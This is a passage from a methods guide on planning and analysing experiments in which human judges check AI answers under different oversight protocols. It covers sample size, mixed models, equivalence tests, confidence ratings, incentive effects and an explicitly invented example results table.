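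The required sample size grows much more if the protocol helps only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on a quarter of the cases, and judges without the protocol are right on 80% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, which is 70% overall. If the protocol raises the 40% to 48% and changes nothing else, overall accuracy rises by only 2 points.

| What the researcher tests | Independent verdicts per group | People per group, ten verdicts each |
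|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, 70% to 78% | 468 | 89 |
| AI-wrong cases only, 40% to 48%, a quarter of cases | 600 on AI-wrong cases | 276 |
| AI-wrong cases only, 40% to 48%, half of cases | 600 on AI-wrong cases | 168 |
| Overall accuracy, 70% to 72% | 8,077 | 1,535 |

Testing for an effect directly in the cases where the AI is wrong takes less than a fifth as many people as testing for the same effect in overall accuracy. Making half of the AI's answers wrong reduces the number of people needed further, but it also makes the error rate less realistic.

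Another way to reduce the number of participants is to have each judge use both protocols, so that differences in skill cancel out. In the first example, 84 people who gave five verdicts under each protocol would replace 178 people in two separate groups. This assumes that judges who are skilled under one protocol are also skilled under the other, and that nothing they learn under the first affects their verdicts under the second, which is often doubtful.

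Adding judges can't make up for having too few questions. Suppose a protocol's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 questions, that variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 3.4 points, however many people take part. Detecting an 8-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of about 2.9, so the study needs at least 28 questions. Liu and colleagues collected only one verdict per person, which removes the problem of repeated verdicts from the same person, but their 369 verdicts covered only four stories.

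For complicated designs, researchers can simulate the study many times and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a model fitted to a 57-person pilot to simulate studies with 100 to 500 participants, then settled on 300.

A pilot is a poor guide to the size of an effect. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) based its sample size on a pilot in which people rated AI-altered posts as more trustworthy than human-written ones, but the main study didn't confirm the difference. It is safer to use the pilot to estimate how much judges and questions vary, and to base the sample size on the smallest improvement worth having.

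### Analysing repeated verdicts

A researcher who ignores the design effect in the analysis will get too many false positives. With ten verdicts per judge and a ρ of 0.1, the true standard error is 1.38 times the one an ordinary test calculates. If the protocol has no effect, the researcher will find a significant difference about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With 50 verdicts per judge, the rate rises to about 42%.

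The usual solution is a mixed model. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, it could be

log-odds of a correct verdict = β₀ + β₁ × *protocol* + β₂ × *wrong* + β₃ × *protocol* × *wrong* + *judge* + *question*

Here *protocol* is 1 for judges who used the protocol and 0 for the others, and *wrong* is 1 if the AI's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The protocol's effect is β₁ when the AI is right and β₁ + β₃ when it is wrong. The last two terms are random effects, which treat each judge's skill and each question's difficulty as draws from wider populations. Leaving out the question term means treating 50 verdicts on one unusually easy question as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If the protocol probably helps more on some questions than on others, the model should also let the protocol's effect vary by question.

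Spillner and colleagues' analysis of reliance included random effects for both participants and tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The model for over-reliance in that study had the same interaction between the kind of help and the AI's correctness, but it included a random effect only for participants, so its results generalise more reliably to new people than to new sentences.

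Mixed models can also fail. Recchia and colleagues planned to include random effects for people and questions, along with several other predictors. With only four questions per person, some of the models failed to converge or estimated one of the random effects as practically zero. They also reported simpler models that treated all the answers as independent.

A preregistration can include a fallback analysis that still accounts for repeated verdicts from the same judge. One option is logistic regression with standard errors clustered by participant, as used in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Another is to resample judges, keeping each judge's verdicts together, and see how much the result varies.

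### When the difference is not significant

Suppose two protocols score 71% and 73%, with 89 people per group and ten verdicts per person. The 2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −3.7 to 7.7, so it isn't significant. But it would be a mistake to call the protocols equally good, because the second could still be more than 7 points better.

An equivalence test can show that two protocols are practically equal. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and then tests whether the difference is greater than −5 and whether it is less than +5. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. In the example, that interval runs from −2.8 to 6.8, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If both protocols had a true accuracy of 70%, each group would need about 1,440 independent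 verdicts, or 273 people giving ten verdicts each, for an 80% chance of passing the test.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used this method to test whether labelling a partner as an AI affects how much people contribute to a group. The researchers set the limits at 5 tokens either way, or 5% of what each person had to spend, and their 90% interval ruled out effects larger than about 4 tokens. They had preregistered a sample-size calculation based on the pilot effect, but that effect was so close to zero that the study would have needed an unrealistic number of people, so they changed the plan and reported the change.

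A related mistake is to compare two groups' p-values instead of comparing the groups directly. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who saw no arguments were significantly less accurate than the AI alone (69% against 75%, p = 0.003), and people who read arguments for both answers were not (73% against 75%, p = 0.37). This doesn't establish that the arguments brought people up to the AI's level, because the second group's interval ran from 69% to 77%. The planned model for comparing the two groups' gains in accuracy failed to converge, and a simpler one found no significant difference.

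### When to ask about confidence, and whether asking matters

The right time to ask judges how sure they are of a verdict is just after they give it, before they get any feedback. Once they know the correct answer, it will influence their report of how sure they were.

Earlier cases can also influence a judge's confidence rating. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed, and that this effect continued after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on each decision weakened the effect, so every group should get the same amount of feedback. If each judge uses two protocols, confidence picked up under the first may carry over to the second, so the researcher should randomise the order and analyse the first half separately.

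Confidence ratings collected before participants receive help are also useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solved visual puzzles, and their first answer differed from the AI's on 206 occasions. On those occasions, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their initial confidence was at the lowest of five levels and 36% of the time when it was at the highest. Including initial confidence in the analysis can therefore explain some of the variation between verdicts and make the estimate of the protocol's effect more precise.

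Judges can rate their initial confidence only if they give an initial answer, and giving one may change how they use the help. Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced over-reliance, but Spillner and colleagues later found that it increased over-reliance. An experimenter can test for this effect by randomly assigning some judges in each group to skip the initial answer.

A rise in confidence between the two ratings is hard to interpret by itself. In the second experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, 300 people planned events, and those randomly assigned to receive AI advice ended up more confident in both themselves and the AI.

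Asking people for their confidence can change their decisions. In a task from *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students briefly saw two squares and chose the one with more dots. They were right 79.2% of the time when they only chose a side and 79.8% when they chose a side and then rated their confidence. Accuracy fell to 71.3% when they did both at once by choosing between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right".

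Some oversight experiments also combine the verdict and confidence questions, including Michael and colleagues' debates, where judges divided their belief between the answers. The effect was found with dots shown for only 160 milliseconds, so it may be much smaller for someone with a transcript and plenty of time. Still, asking for the verdict first and the confidence on the next screen takes almost no extra effort.

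Even separate confidence ratings might affect answers to later questions. *Rating our certainty* (Double, Pinkus and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which confidence ratings improved accuracy, reduced it or made no difference. In its own experiments, people who rated their confidence gave more extreme opinions about paintings but less extreme estimates of the paintings' ages. A similar effect could matter when judges rate the quality of an AI's work rather than its correctness. But the largest study, *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children’s Academic Assessment Performance?*, followed 795 schoolchildren over six rounds of tests and found evidence that the ratings had no effect on their scores.

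The wording of the confidence question may also matter. In the 2019 experiments on reasoning, asking how "confident" people were made no overall difference to their scores, but it seemed to help people who expected to do well and hurt those who expected to do badly. Asking how "likely" the answer was to be correct had no significant effect of this kind, but the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other, and the "likely" ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers should therefore use the same wording in every group. If they suspect that the question affects judges differently under different protocols, they can leave it out for some judges.

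### What paying for accuracy does

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on human–AI decisions and found that 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts they chose, and few discussed how pay might have affected their results.

Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9% on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, a difference that could be chance. But on the sentences the AI had misjudged, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). They were probably trying harder on difficult sentences. They weren't resisting bad advice, because they never saw the AI's verdict.

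Seeing the AI's search results and selected evidence raised raters' accuracy by 6.0 points without the bonus and 3.5 points with it, and only the first gain was significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of assistance, but the two gains are too close together, given their standard errors, to show this. The raters with both help and a bonus also started a week after the others. Timing matters in this task, because by a later round the unassisted raters' accuracy on the same sentences had risen to 74.1% and the evidence no longer helped. Researchers should therefore run all groups at the same time.

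It isn't clear whether pay reduces over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* as evidence that larger bonuses do, but they did not find this in their own study. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on its mistakes than raters without help. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, telling people about a £6 bonus had no significant effect. However, that bonus depended on whether the AI they had questioned did much better on similar questions when it imitated their strategy, and nobody earned it.

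A bonus can also make people rely on the AI too little. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses meant to encourage people's own effort cut a measure of reliance from 0.51 to 0.13 or 0.20, depending on the scheme. People relied on the AI less regardless of whether it was better than they were. Both groups in an oversight experiment should therefore have the same bonus, and it should reward correct verdicts rather than disagreement or effort.

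Judges' pay should also match how the researcher scores their verdicts. Suppose judges lose $2 for accepting a wrong answer and $1 for rejecting a correct one. A judge who thinks the AI is 60% likely to be right should reject its answer, because the expected loss is 60 cents for rejecting and 80 cents for accepting. If the researcher reports plain accuracy, this sensible decision will usually count as a mistake.

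Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) warn against this mismatch in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They also found that only ten of 39 studies claiming to show flawed decisions had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Without that information, a comparison between two randomly assigned groups is still valid, but the researcher can't say that either group reasoned badly.

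Matching probabilities is an alternative to the Brier rule for confidence ratings. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* used this method, which treats each rating as a bet. In a simple version, a computer draws a random percentage. If it is higher than the judge's stated confidence, the judge gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, the judge wins the prize if the verdict is right. If a judge is 74% confident but reports 88%, a draw of 80% leaves the judge with a 74% chance of winning instead of an 80% chance. Because there is only one prize to win or lose, people who dislike risk also do best by reporting their confidence honestly.

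### A model results table

The results below are invented. There are two groups of 280 judges, and each judge gives ten verdicts on an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time. The comparison group sees the AI's answer and its argument, as in open consultancy, and the protocol group also sees a criticism. The researchers preregistered accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong as the primary outcome, and 8 percentage points as the smallest worthwhile gain. The intervals allow for repeated verdicts from the same judge and assume that the effect varies little between questions.

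| Outcome | Comparison | Protocol | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, AI wrong (primary)** | 40% | 54% | +14 points (8 to 20) |
| Accuracy, AI right | 88% | 86% | −2 points (−5 to 1) |
| Accuracy, all cases | 76% | 78% | +2 points (−1 to 5) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.92 | 1.18 | +0.26 (0.07 to 0.45) |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 76% | −5 points (−8 to −2) |
| Mean confidence | 82% | 78% | −4 points (−6 to −2) |
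| Calibration (confidence minus accuracy) | +6 points | 0 points | −6 points (−10 to −2) |
| Discrimination (area under the curve) | 0.62 | 0.68 | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| Trust rating, 1–7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | −0.4 (−0.6 to −0.2) |
| Minutes per verdict | 4.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 (2.1 to 2.9) |

These results support the claim that the protocol helps judges catch the AI's mistakes. For every 1,000 answers, judges accepted 35 fewer wrong ones and rejected 15 more correct ones, and the higher *d′* shows that they hadn't just become more suspicious. Agreement, confidence and trust all fell, so researchers who measured only those three would probably have rejected a protocol that works.

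The protocol also adds 2.5 minutes per verdict, or about 71 minutes for each additional error caught. Extra time without the protocol might produce the same benefit, which a third group could test.

Other results for the two kinds of accuracy would lead to different conclusions.

| Change when the AI is wrong | Change when the AI is right | The claim that the protocol works |
|---|---|---|
| +14 points (8 to 20) | −2 points (−5 to 1) | Supported |
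| +14 points (8 to 20) | −11 points (−14 to −8) | Weakened, because judges mostly reject more of everything |
| +1 point (−5 to 7) | 0 points (−3 to 3) | Weakened, because the interval excludes the 8 points the researchers wanted |
| +5 points (−1 to 11) | 0 points (−3 to 3) | Open, because the interval includes both 0 and 8 |

In the second row, overall accuracy falls from 76% to 71%, and *d′* is 0.84, slightly lower than in the comparison group. In the third row, a rise in confidence would make the result worse. The twelve-person study of agent checking found much the same pattern but was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, so it belongs in the fourth row.

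If researchers who get the fourth result keep adding judges, checking after every batch and stopping once the interval excludes zero, they would produce many false positives. They can run a new preregistered study instead. Alternatively, the original plan can state when they will look at the data and set a stricter significance threshold for each look.
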